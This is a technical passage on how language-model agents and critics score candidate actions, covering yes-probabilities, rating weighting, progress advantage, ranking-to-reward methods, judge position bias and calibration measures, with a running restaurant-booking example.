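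Software must turn the words into numbers before combining them, and the choice of numbers can change which action wins. Suppose that scrolling is rated "maybe" three times, while the premature press is rated "sure" once and "impossible" twice. If "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" count as 1, 0.5 and 0, scrolling wins with an average of 0.50 to 0.33. If they count as 20, 1 and 0, the premature press wins with an average of 6.7 to 1.

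These classes also suit the Game of 24 better than the web. A wrong operation in the game permanently uses up two numbers, and arithmetic can determine whether 24 is still reachable. On the booking form, no move makes a booking impossible, because the agent can go back. A critic that answered the question literally would therefore label all four moves "sure" or "maybe".

### The probability of "yes"

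Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software can read these probabilities directly, which shows something the reply alone doesn't: how close a model that answered "maybe" came to writing something else.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this for answers to questions. The model first proposes an answer and then has to label that answer true or false. Its probability for "true" is the score, called P(True). In RAP, the question is "Is this reasoning step correct?", and the score is the probability that the next word is "Yes". For an agent, one could ask whether an action helps to complete the instruction and compute

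$$u(a) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.18 for opening the date field, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Without the division, the score would be 0.54, and a model that often begins its replies with some other word would give low scores for reasons unrelated to the action.

Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation is harder for models than judging other true-or-false statements, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to evaluate one answer helped, although the score is then no longer strictly pointwise. Including examples in the prompt also improved calibration.

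How much a yes-or-no score helps depends on the task. When Hao and colleagues used only this score to guide RAP's search through the block puzzles, RAP solved 14% of them. It solved 46% using only the action's probability and 2% using no score. On grade-school mathematics, the yes-or-no score helped more than the action's probability. With one round of search, RAP reached 35.0% accuracy when it scored actions only by how often the model's repeated answers to a sub-question agreed. Adding the yes-or-no score raised accuracy to 41.0%, while adding the action's probability instead raised it to 37.3%. With ten rounds, the gain from the yes-or-no score shrank to 0.3 points. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that a model can often spot an arithmetic slip that it failed to avoid, but judging a block move requires planning several moves ahead.

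### Averages over ratings and over judgments

The same trick works for a rating scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes G-Eval, a method that weights every possible rating by its probability:

$$u(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot \frac{P(s)}{\sum_{s'=1}^{5} P(s')}.$$

Suppose the critic's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 are as follows.

| Next action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted rating |
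|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the date field | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Press "Find a table" with the default date | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.1 |

A critic that wrote only its most likely rating would give both moves a 4. The weighted rating is lower for the premature press because the critic assigned a much higher probability to a 2 for that move than for the other.

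Commercial services often reveal only a few of these probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) requests the five most likely tokens at each position, finds the position where the rating appears, and rescales the probabilities of the valid ratings. A rating missing from the five gets a probability of zero. The alternative is to run the critic repeatedly and count how often it gives each rating, as *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does with 20 runs.

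All of this gets more complicated when the critic reasons before its verdict. Reasoning gives it room to look ahead, which a single "yes" does not. In a Game of 24 prompt from *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), the worked example for 11 and 12 lists 23, 1, 132 and 0.91 as the possible results and only then concludes "impossible". But once a critic has written that the form still shows the wrong date, it will almost certainly give a low rating, and the probabilities at that point record hardly any doubt. The doubt lies in the reasoning, which could have gone differently. *G-VEval* (2024) writes the probability of a rating as an average over possible lines of reasoning $R_j$:

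$$P(s) = \sum_j P(s \mid R_j)\,P(R_j).$$

*G-VEval* judges captions for images and videos. Its expected rating barely changed from one sampled line of reasoning to the next, so one sample was enough.

Koh and colleagues scored each web page by sampling 20 lines of reasoning from GPT-4o and averaging the verdicts. Success counted as 1, a failure that was on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure as 0. If one judgment of the page after the premature press is "success", 13 are "on the right track" and six are "failure", the score is $(1 + 13 \times 0.5)/20 = 0.375$. A single judgment in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.27, and the mean of 20 has one of about 0.06. Averaging 20 judgments can therefore often separate two pages whose scores differ by 0.1 or 0.2, which a single judgment can't do reliably.

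On 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. With search, it succeeded 28.5% of the time when the critic judged each page once, 32.5% with five judgments per page and 37.0% with 20. Replacing the critic with the benchmark's true success signal raised the rate to 43.5%. With LLaVA, a smaller open model, as the critic, the agent reached only 30.0% with 20 judgments per page. LLaVA could process only one screenshot, so the missing history may explain part of the gap.

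Averaging removes only the noise between judgments. If the critic misreads the default date as 22 May all 20 times, the mean is as wrong as a single judgment would be.

### The probability of the action itself

The actor's own probability of writing an action can also serve as a score. An action usually consists of several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalize long actions. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* uses the geometric mean for answers, which works for actions as well:

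$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens. If the agent writes "CLICK" with probability 0.9 and the number of the date field with probability 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.67. Typing a restaurant's name might take ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, so the product would be 0.35 and the geometric mean 0.90.

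The score depends on which tokens go into the mean. In that paper, four-fifths of the generated tokens belonged to the format's punctuation and labels or to a longer explanatory field, so the main score covers only the short answer. An agent's reasoning causes a similar problem, because an agent that has just written "I should open the date field" will almost certainly click on it, whether or not that is a good idea. Hao and colleagues found the action's probability informative for block moves, which follow a few fixed patterns, but noisy for mathematical steps, where much of the wording is unimportant. For block moves, it was also more reliable near the goal.

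The larger problem is that this score measures habit rather than usefulness. The agent in the booking example opens the date field more often than the party-size field, although both are equally useful. It also presses the button prematurely as often as it scrolls, although scrolling is clearly better.

### Progress advantage

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed correcting for habit by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. If training made an action more likely, that action presumably led to more reward. They call the resulting score the progress advantage.

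The derivation runs Agent Q's Theorem 1 in reverse. The theorem gives the best policy for known Q-values when training penalizes drift, whereas Oh and colleagues start from the policy. Taking logarithms of the theorem's formula, with $Z(s)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s).$$

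In this penalized problem, the value of a situation is the average Q-value of the trained agent's choices minus the penalty for drifting:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{*}}\!\left[Q(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right].$$

By the previous equation, the expression in brackets equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ for every action, so $V(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. Hence

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

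In the booking example with $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training raised the probability of opening the date field from 50% to about 59.4%, so the progress advantage of that move is $0.1 \times \log(59.4/50) = +0.017$. The party-size field has the same progress advantage, so the agent's preference for dates over party sizes no longer affects the score. The premature press gets $-0.28$ and scrolling gets $-0.08$. These numbers differ slightly from the advantages in the earlier table because $V$ now refers to the trained agent and includes the penalty, but the differences between moves are the same.

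Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward for a step, but this works only if each action has a predictable result. If a website could respond to an action in several ways, extra terms remain in the formula for the reward. These terms don't affect the advantage, because the Q-value already averages over the possible responses.

The result is exact only if training found the best policy, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this for a released model. Many developers also use training methods that limit how far the policy moves in each update instead of applying a penalty. Oh and colleagues show that such limits keep the two policies close together, but closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the formula holds. The Q-value also refers to whatever the developer rewarded, which may have had little to do with booking tables. Further training on WebShop's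 shopping tasks did improve the score. Using it to pick the best of eight attempts then succeeded 38% of the time, up from 35%.

The idea worked best in a small experiment where the true reference model was available. In the puzzle game Sokoban, selecting by score found a successful attempt among 128 for each of 64 starting positions. With a related but different reference model, selecting by score beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Such a substitute is usually necessary in practice, because developers rarely release the exact model from which reinforcement learning started.

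Oh and colleagues also compared how well the progress advantage and a prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted which of an agent's attempts at simulated customer-service tasks had succeeded. They used AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four agents, the progress advantage had an AUROC of 0.72–0.87 on airline tasks, compared with 0.52–0.73 for the judge. On retail tasks, the judge's AUROC was higher for three of the four agents, by 0.15 to 0.22.

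These figures favor the progress advantage because the formula gives a score for each token, and Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into a score for the attempt, then reported the best one for each case. When the same way of combining scores was used throughout, the judge had a better average rank among eight methods, 2.00 against 3.75. There were only 50 airline tasks, and Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. The judge was also a separate, more powerful model, so these results don't show how the progress advantage compares with an agent's stated opinion of its own work.

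Only one of the main tests concerned single steps. The task was to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, and the method picked the step with the lowest progress advantage. On one of the benchmark's two parts, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained specifically to find such mistakes.

### What the scores cost

The table counts the extra model runs needed to score four candidate moves once. For comparison, Agent Q's ranking procedure takes three.

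| Score | Extra runs for four moves | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | 4 | No |
| Verbal class, three verdicts per move | 12 | No |
| Probability of "yes" | 4, one token each | Yes |
| Probability-weighted rating | 4, one token each | Yes |
| Mean of 20 reasoned judgments | 80 | No |
| Probability of the action | 0 | Yes |
| Progress advantage | 4, with no new text | Yes, from both versions |

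A search multiplies this work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts Tree of Thoughts at about 280 model calls per Game of 24 puzzle, with four calls for each of about 70 positions. Koh and colleagues' search could examine 20 pages before the agent committed to a path, or 400 judgments in total. They estimate that proposing actions still cost about twice as much as judging pages, because the prompts for proposing were longer.

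The progress advantage requires no additional writing, but both versions of the model have to run. Together, the two versions of a nine-billion-parameter model take up about 36 gigabytes of memory. An agent built on a closed commercial model usually can't use the method because the company doesn't release the earlier version.

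## How is a ranking turned into scores?

Search and training require numerical scores, but a ranking gives only an order, so developers must choose a rule for turning each position into a score. That choice affects which actions the agent learns to prefer. Asking the critic for ratings would avoid this step, so ranking is worthwhile only if it has some other advantage.

### Why rank at all?

The main argument for ranking is that ratings bunch together. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, where no program can check the answer. As an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike, and a judge model may rate them all between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge rated the same attempts at one example task many times, the ratings varied about as much from one run to the next as from one attempt to another.

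GRPO can make this worse. In its usual form, it also divides each attempt's credit (its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average $\mu$) by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-\mu)^2 .$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This standardisation puts all groups on the same scale, however much their ratings differ. Ratings of 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. So do ratings of 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, even if the differences of 0.01 are pure noise.

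But a ranking doesn't remove this problem by itself, since four indistinguishable attempts still get four different places. Ranking helps only if the judge compares more reliably than it rates, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average ratings of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Both models still picked a winner when they had to choose, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that the judge favored, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

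*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons matched human scores better than ratings did, but only because of where the scores fell on the scale. Comparisons did not order the papers any better. GRPO rescales ratings anyway, so if the same were true of agents, ranking would add little.

### Ways to get a ranking

Agent Q's method of repeated best choice takes $K-1$ calls for $K$ candidates. Most other methods compare two candidates at a time.

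The most thorough way to pair candidates is a round robin, which compares every candidate with every other. A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons because each loser drops out, but it leaves candidates that lost in the same round tied, and the two best may meet in the first round. A third option is to compare every candidate with one fixed candidate, the anchor, but this can miss small differences between two candidates that both beat it.

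Zhang and colleagues combined the last two methods. They first compare candidates with an anchor, which is the attempt the agent produces when it always writes the most probable next token. These comparisons give a rough order, which a knockout tournament then uses to pair the strongest candidate with the weakest, so that good candidates don't eliminate each other early.

| Method | Calls for $K$ candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
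|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best choice | $K-1$ | 3 | 7 |
| All pairs | $K(K-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 |
| Knockout | $K-1$ | 3 | 7 |
| Comparison with an anchor | $K-1$ | 3 | 7 |
| Anchor, then knockout | $2(K-1)$ | 6 | 14 |

The pairwise methods need twice as many calls if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with each method, using groups of eight, and measured how often judges preferred its travel plans to those of a stronger model. Judges preferred the agent's plans 16.4% of the time before this training, 32.9% after training on all pairs, 32.5% with the anchor and knockout combined, and 27.8% with the anchor alone. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings reached 30.2% with as many comparisons as the combined method, so a good initial order seems to matter. But comparing all pairs of the four moves on the booking form takes only six calls,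 so there is little reason to use fewer.

### From places to numbers

The simplest rule spaces the places equally. With rank 0 for the best candidate and $N-1$ for the worst,

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

Suppose the critic ranks the four moves on the booking form in this order: date field, party-size field, scrolling, premature press. The scores and their standardised values follow.

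| Next action | Rank | Score $r$ | $r-\mu$ | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the date field | 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| Open the party-size field | 1 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| Scroll down | 2 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Press "Find a table" with the default date | 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373. Every strict ranking of four candidates produces these four numbers.

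If the critic has compared pairs, one can use the win rate instead:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} o_{ij},$$

where $o_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate $i$ beats $j$, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. When the verdicts are consistent and contain no ties, the date field wins three of its three comparisons, the party-size field two, scrolling one and the premature press none. The win rates are then identical to the equally spaced scores. They differ only when the verdicts include ties or contradict each other.

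The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO, gives each candidate a strength $\beta_i$ in place of a reward, so that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)})$. Fitting finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If two candidates have been compared many times, their strengths differ by roughly the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If the date field beats the premature press in 18 of 20 comparisons, the gap is $\ln(18/2) = 2.20$. If it beats the party-size field in 11 of 20, the gap is $\ln(11/9) = 0.20$. The gap between the party-size field and the premature press should then be 2.00, so the model predicts that the party-size field will win about 88% of the time. The party-size field is only about a tenth of the way down from the date field to the press, whereas equal spacing would have put it a third of the way down.

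The model needs repeated, graded or contradictory verdicts to do this. If each pair meets once and the verdicts are consistent, the date field never loses, and its best-fitting strength is infinite. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding half the sum of the squared strengths to the quantity that the fit minimises, which pulls all strengths towards zero. With this formula and full credit for each win, the four moves get strengths of about 1.16, 0.37, −0.37 and −1.16. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these are 1, 0.66, 0.34 and 0, almost the same as the equally spaced scores. Bradley–Terry's advantage in this system is that it can handle missing comparisons. A raw win rate would favour a candidate that happened to meet weak opponents, whereas the fitted strength takes the opponents into account.

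Bradley–Terry strengths measure how consistently the critic prefers one action to another, so a large gap in strength doesn't have to mean a large gap in usefulness. If the critic always prefers to fill in the date first out of habit, that action will win 20 comparisons out of 20 against an equally useful one.

For a ranking produced by repeated best choice, the natural model is Plackett–Luce, because it describes a ranking as exactly that process. The first choice falls on each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta}$, the chosen candidate leaves the list, and the next choice follows the same rule:

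$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{\beta_j}} .$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the weights $e^{\beta}$ of the four moves are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the table. The probability that the critic ranks them in that order is $\frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.13$. This is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings, but a critic with these strengths would produce a different one 87% of the time. A single ranking is therefore weak evidence about the strengths, and estimating them would require repeating the whole procedure.

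### When a ranking outweighs search results

Suppose Agent Q's blend of ranking and search results used equal spacing, with a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ for the search and a threshold of 0.2 for forming a preference pair.

If the search found the same success rate for all four moves, only the ranking separates them. Neighbours in the ranking differ by $0.5 \times 0.33 = 0.17$ after blending, which is below the threshold, so they form no pair. Moves two places apart differ by 0.33, and the first and last differ by 0.50, so three of the six possible pairs remain.

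This is sensible here because it drops the pair comparing the date field with the equally good party-size field. But the result depends on the length of the list. With three candidates, neighbours differ by 0.25 and form a pair, while with five they differ by 0.125 and don't. So whether two actions become training data can depend on how many others the agent proposed.

The lower-ranked of two actions may have succeeded more often in the search. The table shows how much more often it must have succeeded to change the outcome.

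| Places apart | Ranking still wins if the lower-ranked action's success rate is higher by | Search reverses the pair if it is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never) | 0.73 or more |
| 2 | 0.27 or less | (never) |
| 3 | 0.60 or less | (never) |

A pair that falls between these limits is excluded from the data. At these settings, no amount of search evidence can reverse the order of two actions that are two or more places apart.

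In the case where only members can book and the log-in link is at the bottom of the page, a critic that looks for visible progress may rank the date field first and scrolling last. If the search tries each action ten times, the date field might lead to three bookings and scrolling to eight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the blended values are $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$ for the date field and $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.40$ for scrolling, so training would teach the agent to prefer the date field. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the values are 0.37 and 0.72, so scrolling scores higher, as it should after ten attempts at each.

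### What the order leaves out

A ranking leaves out how much better one move is than the next. In the booking example, the true Q-values were 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, so the first two moves should get the same score, and the largest gap should be between the third move and the premature press. Equal spacing makes all three gaps the same.

It also discards how good the moves are overall. If the booking site is down and every move has almost no chance of success, the critic still ranks one first, and that move gets +1.34. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that tournament rewards can't show whether training is working, for the same reason. An attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group, which improve along with it.

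Allowing ties in the critic's ranking recovers a little of the lost information. If all four moves tie, each has a win rate of 0.5, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. One could also rate the top-ranked action pointwise and discard the whole list if that rating is too low, which requires one more call.

### Position bias

Judges often favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this, researchers show the judge the same two candidates in both orders and count how often it picks the same position twice, and therefore a different candidate each time.

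Swapping the order of two texts can often change which one a model prefers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare news summaries that were all nearly the same length relative to their articles. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the prompt layout. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found flip rates of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another.

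*Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A model with a low figure can still flip often, because flips towards the first position can cancel flips towards the second.

The position a model favours can also change with the prompt's layout. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the model favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them reversed the preference of three of the four models. A critic that reads a web page and a list of actions might likewise favour whichever action is next to the page, though the experiment didn't test this.

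The standard remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose the date field has a true advantage of 0.2 over the party-size field on the Bradley–Terry scale, and appearing first adds 1.0 to a field's score. The critic picks the date field 77% of the time when it comes first and 31% of the time when it comes second. The average is 54%, close to the 55% that an unbiased critic would give. Zhang and colleagues do this for every pair, which doubles the number of calls. Zhou and colleagues avoid the second call by choosing each pair's order at random, so the bias becomes noise that favours no candidate on average. Swapping is less simple for repeated best choice, since four actions have 24 possible orders, but software can shuffle the list before each question.

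Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties without other changes increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Adding the option raised DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8% in one layout, even though the model almost never declared a tie. When judges could declare ties and also wrote an analysis under four criteria before comparing, disagreement fell by 44–65% relative to judging each criterion without either change. But much of the resulting agreement consisted of ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders for 51–67% of the pairs and chose the same winner in both for only 9–29%, so a system that needs preference pairs would get relatively few of them.

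Position bias damages a ranking less when it affects pairs of nearly equal strength. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two strengths, so an error between near-equals has almost no effect. In their tests on school texts and student essays, the verdicts that flipped when the two texts were swapped were concentrated on such close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of all pairs, but its overall ranking wasn't significantly less accurate than that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Consistency on distant pairs predicted the ranking's accuracy well, but overall consistency did not predict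 it reliably.

This is encouraging for the booking form, where confusing the date and party-size fields does no harm. But Brocai and Becker ranked 200 texts at a time, so each text was compared many times and errors could average out. With four actions, each is compared only three times. DPO also trains on single pairs, so the model still learns from an arbitrary verdict between two equal actions unless a threshold removes it.

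### Circular preferences

A critic's pairwise comparisons may not fit any single ranking. For example, it may rate the date field above the party-size field, the party-size field above scrolling, and scrolling above the date field.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such inconsistencies in 4–8% of triples of chatbot answers with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and in 21–23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest when all three answers came from similarly good models. Position bias explains part of the inconsistency, because GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose as its verdicts depended more on the order in which the answers appeared. Some inconsistencies remained even when every verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped.

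The later studies found few true cycles. When Zarei and colleagues' judges named a consistent winner in every pair of a triple, at most 1.7% of those triples were circular, although as few as 117 of 800 triples met that condition. Brocai and Becker found no cycles. Nearly all the inconsistencies they found were milder cases in which the judge can't separate A from B or B from C but does separate A from C. A judge that can't detect small differences would be expected to produce this pattern, which is compatible with a consistent underlying order.

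Having a model reason before its verdict doesn't fix inconsistent rankings. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), step-by-step reasoning made pairwise rankings more accurate but less transitive. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced position bias but increased inconsistency.

The ranking method determines what happens to a cycle. Repeated best choice hides it, because the procedure always returns a complete order. In a knockout, the winner depends on the draw. Comparing all pairs keeps the cycle visible. If the first three moves on the booking form beat each other in a circle and all beat the premature press, the four win rates are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. After standardisation, the three moves get +0.58 each and the press gets −1.73. These scores are a fair summary of the critic's comparisons.

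A single anchor is also risky because the ranking can depend on which anchor is used. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a fixed opponent, with each of the 20 as the opponent in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths gave a ranking that agreed slightly better with human preferences than the standard single-opponent ranking did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% compared with 95.0% after both were corrected for answer length. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* mentions a further weakness of Elo ratings, which update the strengths after each match and so depend on the order in which the matches are processed.

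### Training on rankings

Three systems from 2026 use such scores as rewards. ArenaRL ranks whole trajectories, Reasoning Arena ranks written solutions to problems, and Tournament-GRPO ranks research reports. None of them ranks single actions, and in the main experiments each uses a larger, separate model as the judge. They are therefore evidence about converting rankings into rewards, but not about self-critique.

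ArenaRL trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the anchor and knockout method, equal spacing and standardisation. The judge reads each attempt's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer. After training with groups of 16 attempts, the agent's travel plans won 41.8% of comparisons with the stronger model's plans. An agent trained using GRPO with pointwise ratings won 16.4%, the same as before training. On research tasks, ArenaRL's agent produced a valid answer 99% of the time, while the pointwise agent did so 17% of the time.

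These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking. The judge for the pointwise agents saw only the final answers, so ArenaRL's judge had more information. The judge used in training, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the final test. However, Zhang and colleagues found 73.9% agreement between the judges' verdicts and human ones.

Reasoning Arena trains a model on mathematics and science problems, mostly using a program that checks the answers. It uses a judge only when all attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, because ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal. This happened for nearly half of the groups of attempts. To reduce the number of judge calls, the system compares each new solution with the best, worst and median of those already finished, then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. A group of eight takes at most 18 calls, instead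 of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

| Reward | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 46.3 |
| Tournament for every group | 51.6 |
| Checker, with pointwise ratings where it can't separate attempts | 51.3 |
| Checker, with all-pairs tournaments there | 53.5 |
| Checker, with the 18-call tournaments there | 53.9 |

Having a judge rate the otherwise useless groups accounts for 5.0 of the 7.6 points gained. Replacing the ratings with a tournament adds 2.2 to 2.6 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that among wrong solutions, the judge preferred structured attempts to unsupported guesses. A ranking can't show that every candidate failed, but this matters less here because the checker has already established it.

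Tournament-GRPO trains Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. It shuffles eight reports, divides them into small groups and has the judge choose which advance. Each report that advances gets a point. The system repeats the tournament up to eight times and rescales the total points to run from 0 to 1. Repetition makes the scores finer and gives another chance to a report that lost an early match by bad luck.

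After two passes through the training data, the best of ten tournament designs scored 55.09 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 50.57 for all-pairs comparison. The strongest alternative was GDPO, a method based on pointwise ratings, which scored 50.71, so the gain was 4.38 points rather than the 4.52 that Yang and colleagues report. That gain is for the best design only, and four of the ten scored below all-pairs comparison. More repetitions didn't consistently raise the score. With groups of four, it was 53.64 after two repetitions, 46.04 after three and 55.09 after eight. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same model served as judge in training and in the main test, so differences of a few points between designs may be due to chance or to that judge's preferences.

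## How accurate are the scores?

Every scoring method described so far depends on how well the critic's judgments match what the actions achieve. Since 2025, several teams have measured that match for single steps.

### Three measures

Accuracy can only be measured over many actions. A score of 0.7 for one action can't be right or wrong, because the action either helps or it doesn't. Most studies use one or more of three measures.

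The expected calibration error, or ECE, shows whether the scores are at the right level. Researchers sort the actions into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its actions that were good:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| .$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of actions in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of actions, $\text{acc}$ is the share of good actions, and $\text{conf}$ is the average score.

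The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score $z_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used in the tests of the progress advantage. Here it is the chance that a good action scores higher than a bad one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the scores.

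Suppose a critic gives five actions a score of 0.9, and three of them are good. It gives five others 0.4, and one of them is good. The first group's scores are 0.3 too high and the second group's are 0.2 too high, so the ECE is 0.25. The table compares this critic with two others on the same ten actions.

| Critic | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
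| Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| Same order, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The last critic gives every action the same score. It is perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten actions are good, but its scores can't help an agent choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns about this case. The last critic also has a better Brier score than the first, which orders the actions fairly well but is overconfident. If a share $p$ of the actions is good, always answering $p$ gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is a useful minimum standard for any critic.

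To pick one of four moves, an agent only needs scores that rank the moves correctly. The values of the scores must also be accurate if the agent uses them to decide whether to go ahead or ask the user.

### GPT-5.4 scores its own steps

The most direct test of self-scoring is the July 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-Next each judged their own proposed actions. The tasks came from four benchmarks: 1,009 recorded web tasks (Mind2Web), 232 tasks on live websites (Mind2Web-Live), 1,000 phone tasks (AMEX) and 200 command-line tasks (InterCode-Bash). These are the results for GPT-5.4:

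| Score | Mind2Web ECE | Mind2Web AUC | Live web AUC | Phone AUC | Command-line AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | 0.707 | 0.340 | – | 0.683 | 0.595 |
| Stated confidence | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.762 | 0.590 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.396 | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.691 | 0.566 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.459 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.765 | 0.524 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.176 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.635 |

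On both web benchmarks, the agent's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating good steps from bad ones, but it was much better on the phone tasks. The difference between Mind2Web and the phone tasks was similar for the other two models.

Part of the difference in ECE comes from the share of good steps, which is 19.4% on Mind2Web and 68.7% on AMEX. A critic that scored every step 0.9 would have an ECE of 0.71 on Mind2Web and 0.21 on AMEX. The share of good steps doesn't explain the difference in AUC. The phone test scores only taps, which may be easier to judge than choices among all the elements of a web page, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

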